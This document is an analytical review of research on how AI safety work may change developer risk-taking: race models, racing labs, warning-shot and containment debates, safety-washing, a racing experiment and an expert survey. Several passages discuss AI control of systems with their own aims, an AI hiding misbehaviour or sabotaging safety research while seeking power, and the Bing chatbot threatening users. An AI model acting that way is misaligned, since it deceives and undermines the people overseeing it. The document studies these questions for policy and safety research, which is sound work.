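In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when rivals would stop developing altogether. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may wipe out both firms' profits forever. The rate at which this happens, called the hazard, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

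Like Trammell's developer, each firm stops when the proportional gain from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. That gain depends on what the rival does, so the model gives a range of stopping points. The firms never stop before the point a firm would choose if its rival had stayed at the starting point. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they also never go past the point where a firm would stop if it assumed that an equally advanced rival would go no further. At that point a firm can stop first without falling behind, because it knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

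The following example is not in the paper. Suppose a firm's payoff is 1 plus its own technology level, all divided by an increasing function of its rival's level. At level t, the proportional gain from going further is 1/(1 + t), whatever the rival has done, so the lower and upper limits are the same. With a hazard of 0.05 per step, the firms stop when 1/(1 + t) = 0.05, or t = 19. Their probability of survival is exp(−0.05 × 19), about 0.39.

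Suppose a safety technique halves the hazard, to 0.025. The firms now stop at 39 and survive with a probability of 0.38, which is slightly lower than without the technique because they go further. If the technique does nothing but both firms believe it has halved the hazard, they also stop at 39, and the probability of survival is 0.14. This shared false belief is an extension of the model, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard. Speed is fixed throughout, so confidence changes how far the firms go but not how fast they get there.

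These are the same numbers that Trammell's formula gives for a developer with k = 1 and S = 20. Rivalry doesn't make these firms develop the technology any further, but it can remove the benefit of developing it. If the function of the rival's technology is also 1 plus its level, two firms with equally advanced technology always earn 1 each, so they run a 61% risk of ruin without earning more than they did at the start.

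One overconfident firm is enough to produce the worst result. Suppose one firm knows that the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.025. The first firm would like both to stop at 19, but its rival will go on to 39. If the first firm stopped alone, it would fall behind and still face the danger, so it keeps up. The probability that both survive is again 0.14.

Rivalry pushes firms to develop technology further when profits depend on who is ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms split a prize that grows with the level of technology, as does the hazard. With their parameters, firms that always split the prize equally stop at a level of 1.0, where the probability of survival is 0.78. If the leader gets a larger share, they may go as far as 3.5, where it is 0.22. Halving the hazard at every level lowers these probabilities to 0.61 and 0.17, because the firms go further. If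 the firms in the second case wrongly believed that the hazard had halved, they could go far enough to lower the probability of survival to 0.03.

Firms may also find out late that a rival has stopped. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If detection is fast, they go only slightly past the usual limit, roughly in proportion to the delay. Better monitoring of rivals shortens this delay, while better control over AI does not, but monitoring also makes it more tempting to wait for the other firm to stop first.

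### When rivals choose their speed

Firms can slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. The leading technology is dangerous only when it is above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing together no faster than the threshold rises.

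If the hazard is low, only racing can last. If it is high, each firm has a reason to slow down even against a rival that always races, so a permanent race breaks down and pacing is stable. At intermediate levels, either can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

The boundaries depend on g, the ratio of the speed at which safety advances to the firms' top speed. Suppose profits grow at a rate of 2 with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the two boundaries are at 1 − g and 2(1 − g). With g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 the firms can pace themselves and avoid all risk. If a safeguard halves the hazard to 0.45, they can no longer do this, so they race and disaster is certain to happen eventually.

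Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If g rises to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is stable even at a hazard of 0.45. The faster the threshold moves, the less a firm gives up by staying at it. A safeguard that makes accidents with poorly understood systems less likely can encourage a race, while research that brings understanding up to the level of the best systems discourages one. This is probably the race models' clearest reason to expect some safety work to slow developers down.

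Pacing gets harder when firms can hide their progress. While a new model is unreleased, a firm can build a lead that its rival can't see. The firms can therefore gain from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models.

### How much of a safety gain racing labs give back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to three competing labs. Each lab decides what share of its computing power goes to capabilities research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. When the labs race, they put half their computing power into this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months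 and run a 6% risk.

The gap arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds, and because each gains from taking the prize from the others. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as it would under the common rule.

Gan then makes safety research more productive. The table compares three cases: what would happen if the racing labs kept their old speed, what they actually do, and what would happen under the best common rule. Some of the durations come from applying Gan's formula to the research shares the paper reports.

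| Productivity of safety research | Risk if racing labs kept their speed | Racing labs: months | Racing labs: risk | Common rule: months | Common rule: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 18 | 75% | 69 | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 17 | 66% | 58 | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 16 | 59% | 50 | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 15 | 44% | 40 | 3.5% |

The racing labs speed up, which offsets 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so better safety research still clearly helps in this model. The best common pace also gets faster, from 69 months to 40 if productivity doubles. Labs that coordinated perfectly would therefore speed up too, so faster development after a safety advance is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

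Pessimism about safety research can also make the labs go faster. When safety research is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, they put 95% of their computing power into capabilities research, the most the model allows, and the risk reaches 89%. A lab slows down only if the extra time adds enough protection, and here it adds too little. If that is right, persuading developers that safety research is hopeless wouldn't necessarily make them cautious.

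A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the coordinated pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. So a single lab that loses confidence in its safeguards can reduce the risk somewhat, but most of the risk depends on the labs that stay confident.

Pressure from a rival also limits how long a regulator can wait for safety research. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* limits delay to one year to represent the time a rival would need to catch up. The lab has 30 months in total, and it needs at least 17 months of research to meet the ceiling on monthly risk, even if it devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, so a regulator that overestimates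 the research will have to exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

Safety work need not affect the pace of development if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single regulated lab that makes this shift and leaves capabilities research alone. The risk falls from 75% to 51%. Slowing capabilities research as well would reduce it by less than one additional percentage point under the same limit on lost services. Slowing research becomes more attractive if that limit is raised.

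The 18 months and the 75% used in all three papers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates from data. The labs' 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan set the strength of competition to reproduce that share. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The direction of the response seems more trustworthy than the figure of about a third.

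### More rivals, and rivals who wait

In Gan's model, two racing labs take about 28 months and face a 53% risk, three take 18 months and face a 75% risk, and four take under 15 months and face an 81% risk. Each additional lab brings its own computing power and leaves every lab counting a smaller share of the total danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed and still find that splitting them among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative value for them on average.

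The two models differ in some respects. If each extra lab in Gan's model adds its own danger rather than taking a share of a fixed total, individual labs may slow down as their number grows. The overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

Sharing capabilities research has a very different effect from sharing safety research. If every lab published its capabilities research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so this result is more a benchmark than a recommendation.

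Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. A system may be unsafe, and if one firm releases early, everyone finds out whether its system is safe. The early firm gets a larger market share, but the firm that waits learns from the other's experience. This learning matters most when the two systems are similar, since a fault in one then suggests a fault in the other.

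When the systems are very likely to be unsafe, neither firm releases early. At a lower risk, one or both may wait for the other to go first, even if they would earn more in total by releasing at the same time. At a still lower risk, both may rush to release even though they would earn more by waiting. A safety improvement can therefore cause a firm that was waiting to learn to start racing. If a disaster would do great harm to society, waiting may be better for everyone else even when it reduces the firms' combined earnings.

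Better private testing doesn't reliably prevent the rush to release. With perfect tests, firms have nothing to learn from an early release, and firms that cared about their combined profits would wait for the results. Competitors may release anyway to secure the market. Accurate tests could fix most of the problem for Trammell's overconfident developer, but a firm in a race may be afraid to wait even if it knows that waiting would be better for both firms.

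### What the models leave out

The developers in these models mostly know the risks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states know how dangerous each version of the technology is, and in Gan's, labs know how productive safety research is. The models are therefore more informative about real safety gains than about misplaced confidence, and the low survival figures for false beliefs depend on extensions to the models. Real developers also disagree about the danger, and the example with one confident firm suggests that this disagreement could matter more than average confidence across an industry.

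In these models, safety progress mostly doesn't depend on the race. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at its own rate, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that labs spend on safety. When Gan raises that share from 5% to 25% for every lab, racing labs increase their research share to 75% and the risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule. Real companies choose safety and speed together, and a reputation for safety may help them win customers, which would weaken the conflict between safety and speed.

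The models also leave out employees, courts and voters who could stop a release. Firms in the models usually count only their own losses, although Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. Including these pressures would make restraint more likely, but it would also mean that a safety improvement had more restraint to remove, so it could either increase or decrease risk compensation.

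Disaster in these models is also usually a single event that ends the game, so developers can't learn from a minor accident at level 10 that they were wrong about the hazard and stop before level 39. Choi and colleagues' model comes closest to allowing this, because a firm can withdraw a system that has proved unsafe.

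## Arguments that preventing small failures leads to larger ones

Real failures vary in severity, unlike the disasters in most of the race models, and a safeguard that prevents a small failure may affect how bad a later one is. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers therefore argue that safety work can do more harm than good.

### A climber who is bound to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't save her from falling in the end. Giving her the chalk could turn a few broken bones into a fatal fall. The same may be true of AI safeguards, according to an argument with four premises:

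1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safeguards raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

The conclusion is that we should not provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so even the small failures in this argument are disasters. They exempt most everyday safety measures, because measures like sterilising surgical instruments don't make the instruments more dangerous over time. They find their own conclusion highly implausible and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

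A made-up example shows how effective safeguards would have to be to reduce expected harm. Suppose failure is certain without safeguards and does 1 unit of harm. Safeguards prevent some failures, but any failure that still happens comes later, when AI is more powerful, and does 10 units of harm. If safeguards prevent failure 80% of the time, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, twice what it was without them. They reduce expected harm only if they prevent failure more than 90% of the time. If the later failure does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 99%.

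The first premise is that no safeguard ever prevents failure outright. Cappelen and colleagues call the rejection of this premise optimism. Because later disasters would involve more powerful systems, an optimist has to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, not only that disasters will become rarer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, rules or devices, and because near-perfect safety requires very precise control, which causing damage does not. They add that even if AI helped safety keep pace with the danger, chance fluctuations would sometimes put the danger ahead.

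These are reasons to expect safeguards to be imperfect, but that doesn't make failure inevitable. If the risk of failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of a failure within a century is 63%, and it approaches certainty after that. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. The first premise therefore holds only if the risk stops falling or falls too slowly, and general points about human fallibility don't show that it will.

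A second response is mitigation, which means expecting AI to fail and trying to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation measures, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They argue that large-scale damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that mitigation may also change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but does 125 units on average. They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so they might be a very good idea.

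The third response, holism, is to consider more than the first failure. People might learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The large disasters may also happen whether or not anyone prevents the small ones. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village, but reply that AI may be different, because a small disaster could make later ones less likely, and because AI that seems safe could attract more funding and so bring the final disaster forward.

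Whether it helps to prevent small failures therefore depends largely on how they affect later ones. In the example where the small failure does 1 unit of damage and the large one does 10, suppose that safeguards prevent only the small failure, and that the large one follows unless the small one makes people change course. If s is the chance that the small failure makes people change course, the expected damage is 1 + 10 × (1 − s) without safeguards and 10 with them. Leaving the safeguards out is better only if s is above 10%. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether a mild failure might change nothing while a worse one would end the climb for good. They call this somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

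Probably the best reply came from a reader in an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, who noted that many of the people most worried about extinction want to halt AI development, which is like asking the climber to come down. The third premise is false for any measure that limits how powerful AI becomes. The argument therefore works only against safeguards that let development continue, and only if failure is nearly certain and a small failure has a fair chance of changing what happens next.

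### Warning shots

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe how a safeguard could prevent one. In their scenario, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody steps in to stop AI from becoming more capable. In 2040, a stronger system bypasses the safeguard and destroys humanity.

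Some AI safety researchers direct this argument at containment, meaning measures that limit the harm from an AI system that may have aims of its own. (They usually call this "AI control", using the word in a narrower sense.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Society will take strong action against dangerous AI only after it has seen AI do real harm.
2. Containment keeps the misbehaviour of weaker systems inside AI companies, where the public doesn't see it.
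3. Containment will eventually fail when systems become strong enough.
4. So, if alignment is going badly, containment makes medium-sized accidents less likely and catastrophe more likely.

On this view, containment matters little if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, society could have stopped most of the weaker systems anyway, because a single agent can't easily overthrow a government or take over an economy. The accident would have done some damage and frightened people, whereas a company that stops the same system internally can announce that its safeguards worked as designed, and nobody is alarmed. A stronger version of the argument, from 2026, is that a company does less harm by releasing a dangerous model, which would at least alert people to the danger, than by privately using it to build the next one.

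The main reply is that people who look for misbehaviour will find more evidence of danger than people who wait for it to escape containment. Nobody will learn of some of the worst misbehaviour, such as an AI system sabotaging a company's safety research, unless the company catches it. A system that is trying to gain power also has little reason to cause obvious damage before it has a good chance of succeeding. If so, the medium-sized accidents may never happen, and containment doesn't prevent any useful warnings. Containment might also stop some catastrophes directly and give researchers more time to work on alignment.

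People who fear the loss of warning shots answer that the public may never see the evidence a company has. A company that catches its model misbehaving may fix the problem quietly and carry on, whereas in aviation it took deaths to make governments act on known problems. The same people also expect accidents of every size, with no gap between harmless incidents and fatal ones. Nobody can settle in advance whether they are right about accident sizes. The lack of public evidence is easier to deal with, because a duty to report what containment catches would inform the public without anyone getting hurt. Companies sometimes publish such evidence voluntarily, as Anthropic did in 2026 after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

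The argument also has an uncomfortable moral implication. Suppose the city in the 2030 scenario has 100,000 inhabitants and the world has 8 billion. If only expected deaths counted, it would be right to let the city be destroyed as long as this lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even be sure that losing the city would lower the risk, since a government that had lost a city might respond by building more powerful AI of its own.

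Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to use it as a convincing argument for safety. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to put more work into using an accident to change policy once it has happened. On this reading, the argument gives no reason to remove a safeguard. But *AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who take warning shots seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over requiring licences before release, partly because liability is less likely to prevent the accident.

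An accident would also have to produce the right reaction. According to *AI Survival Stories*, it must be large enough to convince people, clearly caused by AI, and not preventable by an easy fix. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) adds that the event must come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and turn them against further AI development, and that a workable policy must be ready.

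Few of the accidents people usually imagine would meet all these conditions. If someone caused a pandemic with the help of AI, investigators might never find out that AI was involved, and many people would want more AI to help fight the disease. An attack on power or water supplies could lead to heavy spending on AI for defence. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also notes that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet society has done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. It concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will bring an adequate response, so governments should act now. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar view and adds that the reaction could even backfire.

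*AI Survival Stories* mentions a precedent for accidents leading to restraint: the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But it also notes that cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about 7 million, and neither cars nor polluting devices are generally banned. If accidents rarely lead to restraint, safeguards that prevent them remove few warnings that people would have acted on, and the case against containment is much weaker.

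### What the Bing chatbot can show

Both sides of this debate discuss a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In long conversations it threatened some users, and it told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot available.

Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing techniques, especially training on human feedback, to make its chatbot less blatantly misaligned. They add that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the chatbot made more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm. Better training might have made people feel safer about future systems, even though the same training would not necessarily work on those systems.

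The Sydney case shows that a public failure can raise awareness while doing little damage, but it is much weaker evidence that awareness leads to restraint. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who concluded from the reaction to Sydney that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who already worried about AI saw a warning, while others saw a small bug that Microsoft could easily patch. Sydney was a poor warning shot by the conditions in *AI Survival Stories*, because the damage was small and the problem looked fixable.

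The Sydney episode is also weak evidence about containment in particular. Almost any method of making chatbots behave better could have prevented it, so if it is an argument against containment, it is equally an argument against ordinary training. Nobody knows how people would have reacted to a well-behaved Bing chatbot, so the claim that Microsoft's failure did some good is only a reasonable guess. The episode has no bearing on how people would react to the failures in the climbing argument, which start at 10,000 deaths.

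### A false sense of security

Guest and colleagues' point about a better-trained Sydney belongs to a third argument, which doesn't need any accidents:

1. Decision-makers hold back or regulate AI only while they believe it is dangerous.
2. Some safety work lowers that belief by more than it lowers the danger.
3. So such work can lead to releases that better-informed people would have stopped, or to weaker rules than they would have passed.

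This can happen in several ways. A company may think a particular system is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a possible example. In 2016, online trolls got it to post abusive messages on Twitter, and Microsoft took it down. A safeguard may also cover only some dangers. If developers train a model not to help terrorists with viruses, they may feel reassured and overlook that it still helps with other pathogens.

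A technique can also work well today and fail on more capable systems. People see one well-behaved chatbot after another, correctly judge that current products are low-risk, and wrongly conclude that AI in general is too. This mistake affects laws and budgets more than decisions about any single release, and it could last for years because current products keep behaving well.

Finally, a company may do safety work mainly to look responsible. Guest and colleagues call this safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. It can improve the company's reputation and help it avoid regulation or boycotts. Work that only looks helpful may also be easier or cheaper than work that actually helps. Outsiders have trouble spotting safety-washing because the same techniques often make a product both safer and more useful.

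A natural reply is that these arguments call for better information rather than less safety work. Besides outside audits, Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a technique will still help as systems become more capable, that independent experts publish assessments of companies' safety claims, and that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release. With these measures, a technique that works only on current models still reduces harm from them, and people need not mistake it for a permanent solution.

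This reply is persuasive where someone can check the claim in time. Microsoft could withdraw Tay because the failure was obvious and the damage was limited. Withdrawal is less useful if the first visible failure is a catastrophe. Companies that benefit from looking safe also have little reason to pay for an audit that might show they aren't, so governments or other funders would probably have to pay for it.

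### Problems that leaders cannot see

Leaders may overlook some AI safety problems even if they have accurate information about the known ones. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until the problem is solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead without a solution. Dai argues that work on legible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so its value for preventing an existential catastrophe could be low or even negative.

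Suppose leaders can see one problem that will take five years to solve but can't see another that will take ten. Researchers work on both, and leaders release the system as soon as they know of no unsolved problem. They release it after five years, with the hidden problem half solved. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in three years, the hidden one is only 30% solved at release. If someone instead makes leaders aware of the hidden problem, they wait ten years and release the system with both problems solved. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

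Dai's examples of legible problems include a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Examples of illegible problems are harder to give because readers tend to dismiss them, and the post at first gave none. Dai later listed several in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including the concentration of power in an economy run by AI, people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research if it is bad at philosophy.

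Several readers doubted that leaders wait even for problems they can see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Microsoft's decision to keep its Bing chatbot online after everyone had seen the problem also supports this objection. If leaders don't wait, solving visible problems makes systems safer without speeding up releases. Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay releases. This answer keeps the argument valid but narrows it, perhaps by a lot. One reader argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down because its written specification of how its models should behave was poor, so improving that document reduces risk without speeding up releases much.

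Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. The usual answer, this reader said, is that "good things are good". Dai replied that people who build more powerful AI could say the same, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable. The reader saw a difference, because building a dangerous system does harm more directly than making one safer does. The reader worried instead that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

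Hidden problems are also harder to work on. One critic expects safety research to be most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments and test solutions. The problems will be legible by then, so a rule against working on legible problems would send researchers away when they could achieve the most. Work on a legible problem can also provide the knowledge needed for a less legible one. Dai attributes this point to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but asks whether even less legible problems might be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader observed that problems often become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to get others to see it.

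## Experiments and surveys on perceived safety and risk-taking

Nearly every argument so far depends on the assumption that people take more risk when a danger seems smaller. Experiments can test this directly, but few concern AI. In the closest one, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), pairs of strangers raced each other online at different levels of risk.

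### Two imaginary companies in a race

Of 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, 340 finished. Each played a company competing for "technological supremacy" against one other participant. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

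The winner of a race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in it but did not hurt the other player. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players could see their own current risk on the screen.

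From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. The eight-point gap between this group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for players' nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Nationality could matter because about seven in ten players in the 10% group were South African, compared with fewer than one in four in the 60% group.

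Even if the gap is real, the extra Unsafe play offset only about 2% of the safety gain, far less than in Gan's model of racing labs. Under the 90% maximum, a winner who played like the average participant had a setback risk of 0.564 × 90%, or 51%. If people had kept playing the same way, a 10% maximum would have cut this to 5.6%. With the extra Unsafe play, the risk was 6.4%.

The design left little room for a bigger response in that comparison, since even a winner who always chose Unsafe would have faced only a 10% risk. Players in the 60% group had much more room to respond relative to the 90% group, because always choosing Unsafe would have raised their risk above the 51% of the more dangerous game, but they didn't respond at all.

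The prize may be part of the reason, since a lead of half a step was enough to win all of it. Suppose the maximum setback risk is 90% and the rival chooses Safe in all nine rounds. A player who does the same gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race with a 10% risk of a setback and can expect 99 points, while one who chooses Unsafe every time can expect 12. A little risk-taking therefore raised the expected score at every level of risk, but a lot of it greatly lowered the score at the highest level if the rival was careful. Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, which suggests that many of them either hadn't worked this out or expected their rivals to be reckless. The study's model of the game fits the data best when players respond only weakly to payoffs.

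Players' attitudes to risk didn't help predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's previous choice. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had done so. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which would look like players copying each other. The researchers' preplanned analysis accounts for this, and its estimate of the effect is smaller and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

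The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This effect was statistically significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, with leaders more likely than laggards to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much competition increased Unsafe play.

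If falling behind does drive unsafe development, confidence in control matters less than is usually feared, because a developer that thinks it is losing will cut corners whether or not it thinks doing so is safe. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of leading AI companies, describes a similar "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people respond little to the stated risk than that falling behind drives unsafe development.

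The experiment also doesn't test overconfidence in the technology's safety, because players knew the true risk. And since they alone bore the setback, it can't show how people act when others would share the harm.

### Telling people about a technical fix for the climate

Climate researchers have for years studied a worry similar to the one about a false sense of security over AI. Many people fear that talk of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, and carbon dioxide removal, which would take the gas out of the air, will weaken support for cutting emissions. Researchers call this moral hazard.

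In a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people, Merk and Wagner compared messages about two technical fixes for climate change with ordinary messages about climate change, and measured whether people went on to support a large American environmental charity. Mentioning a technical fix generally neither raised nor lowered support, though there were exceptions when the messengers or wording were extreme. The study's strength is that it measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. But supporting a charity on Facebook is a small act, and someone who does it might still vote against a carbon tax.

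Two other experiments found the opposite of moral hazard. Both used a game in which members of a group decide how much to give up to avert a loss that would hit them all. When Cherry et al. gave players the option of deploying solar geoengineering, average investment in cutting emissions went up. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) also found that the prospect of a risky fix can make people cooperate more.

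In theory the effect could go either way. A player who expects someone else to use the technology may decide that cutting emissions is now pointless, or may cut more so that nobody feels the need to use it. The second reaction makes sense when the technology itself frightens people. Few people fear a technique that makes a chatbot more obedient, so this extra caution probably doesn't carry over to most AI safety work. It might carry over to safeguards that people distrust, such as using one AI system to supervise another.

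The Facebook result seems more relevant to AI, because it suggests that hearing about a possible fix doesn't automatically make people less interested in prevention. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an earlier brief that draws on an article by Merk and Wagner themselves, had called the crowding-out effect "clearly real" and predicted that vested interests would use geoengineering as an excuse to do too little about emissions. Both could be right, because the public may barely react to news of a fix while an oil company, or an AI company that wants to release a product, emphasizes it to a regulator. An experiment on ordinary Facebook users wouldn't detect that kind of lobbying.

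The climate studies also concern a fix that nobody has used at scale, whereas AI companies use their safety techniques every day and can cite results. In a closer test for AI, researchers would tell some participants about a control technique that works and then observe what they do. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* offers a good template for measuring their response. Its pre-registered experiment with 2,284 Americans recorded donations to climate charities, clicks on petition links, and stated support for a carbon tax. An AI version could measure donations to safety groups and support for licensing.

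### Do researchers who trust control want more speed?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, 23% of those who answered said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Respondents also rated their agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

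This fits a wider pattern in the answers. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and that AGI should come sooner rather than later. Those who expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves tend to favour caution. Thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about had no clear link to how fast experts wanted development to go.

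Confidence in control and a preference for faster development are associated in this sample. But the sample is small, and the 7% who never want AGI are only about eight people. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. The ten or so safety researchers rejected the off-switch statement far more strongly than any other group, with an average of 1.3, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in which Field was also taking part.

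Surveying engineers and safety researchers together can produce a correlation between thinking control is easy and wanting faster development that exists in neither group. In a hypothetical sample of 100 engineers and 100 safety researchers, 60% of the engineers think control is easy and 60% want faster development, while both figures are 10% for the researchers. The two opinions are unrelated within each group. In the combined sample, however, 53% of those who think control is easy want faster development, compared with 25% of the rest.

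Of Field's two larger groups, experts in industry were more likely than academics to want AGI as fast as possible (36% against 23%), but they had slightly less faith in the off switch (2.7 against 2.9). With only 18 people from industry, this is weak evidence that confidence in control isn't the main reason experts want speed.

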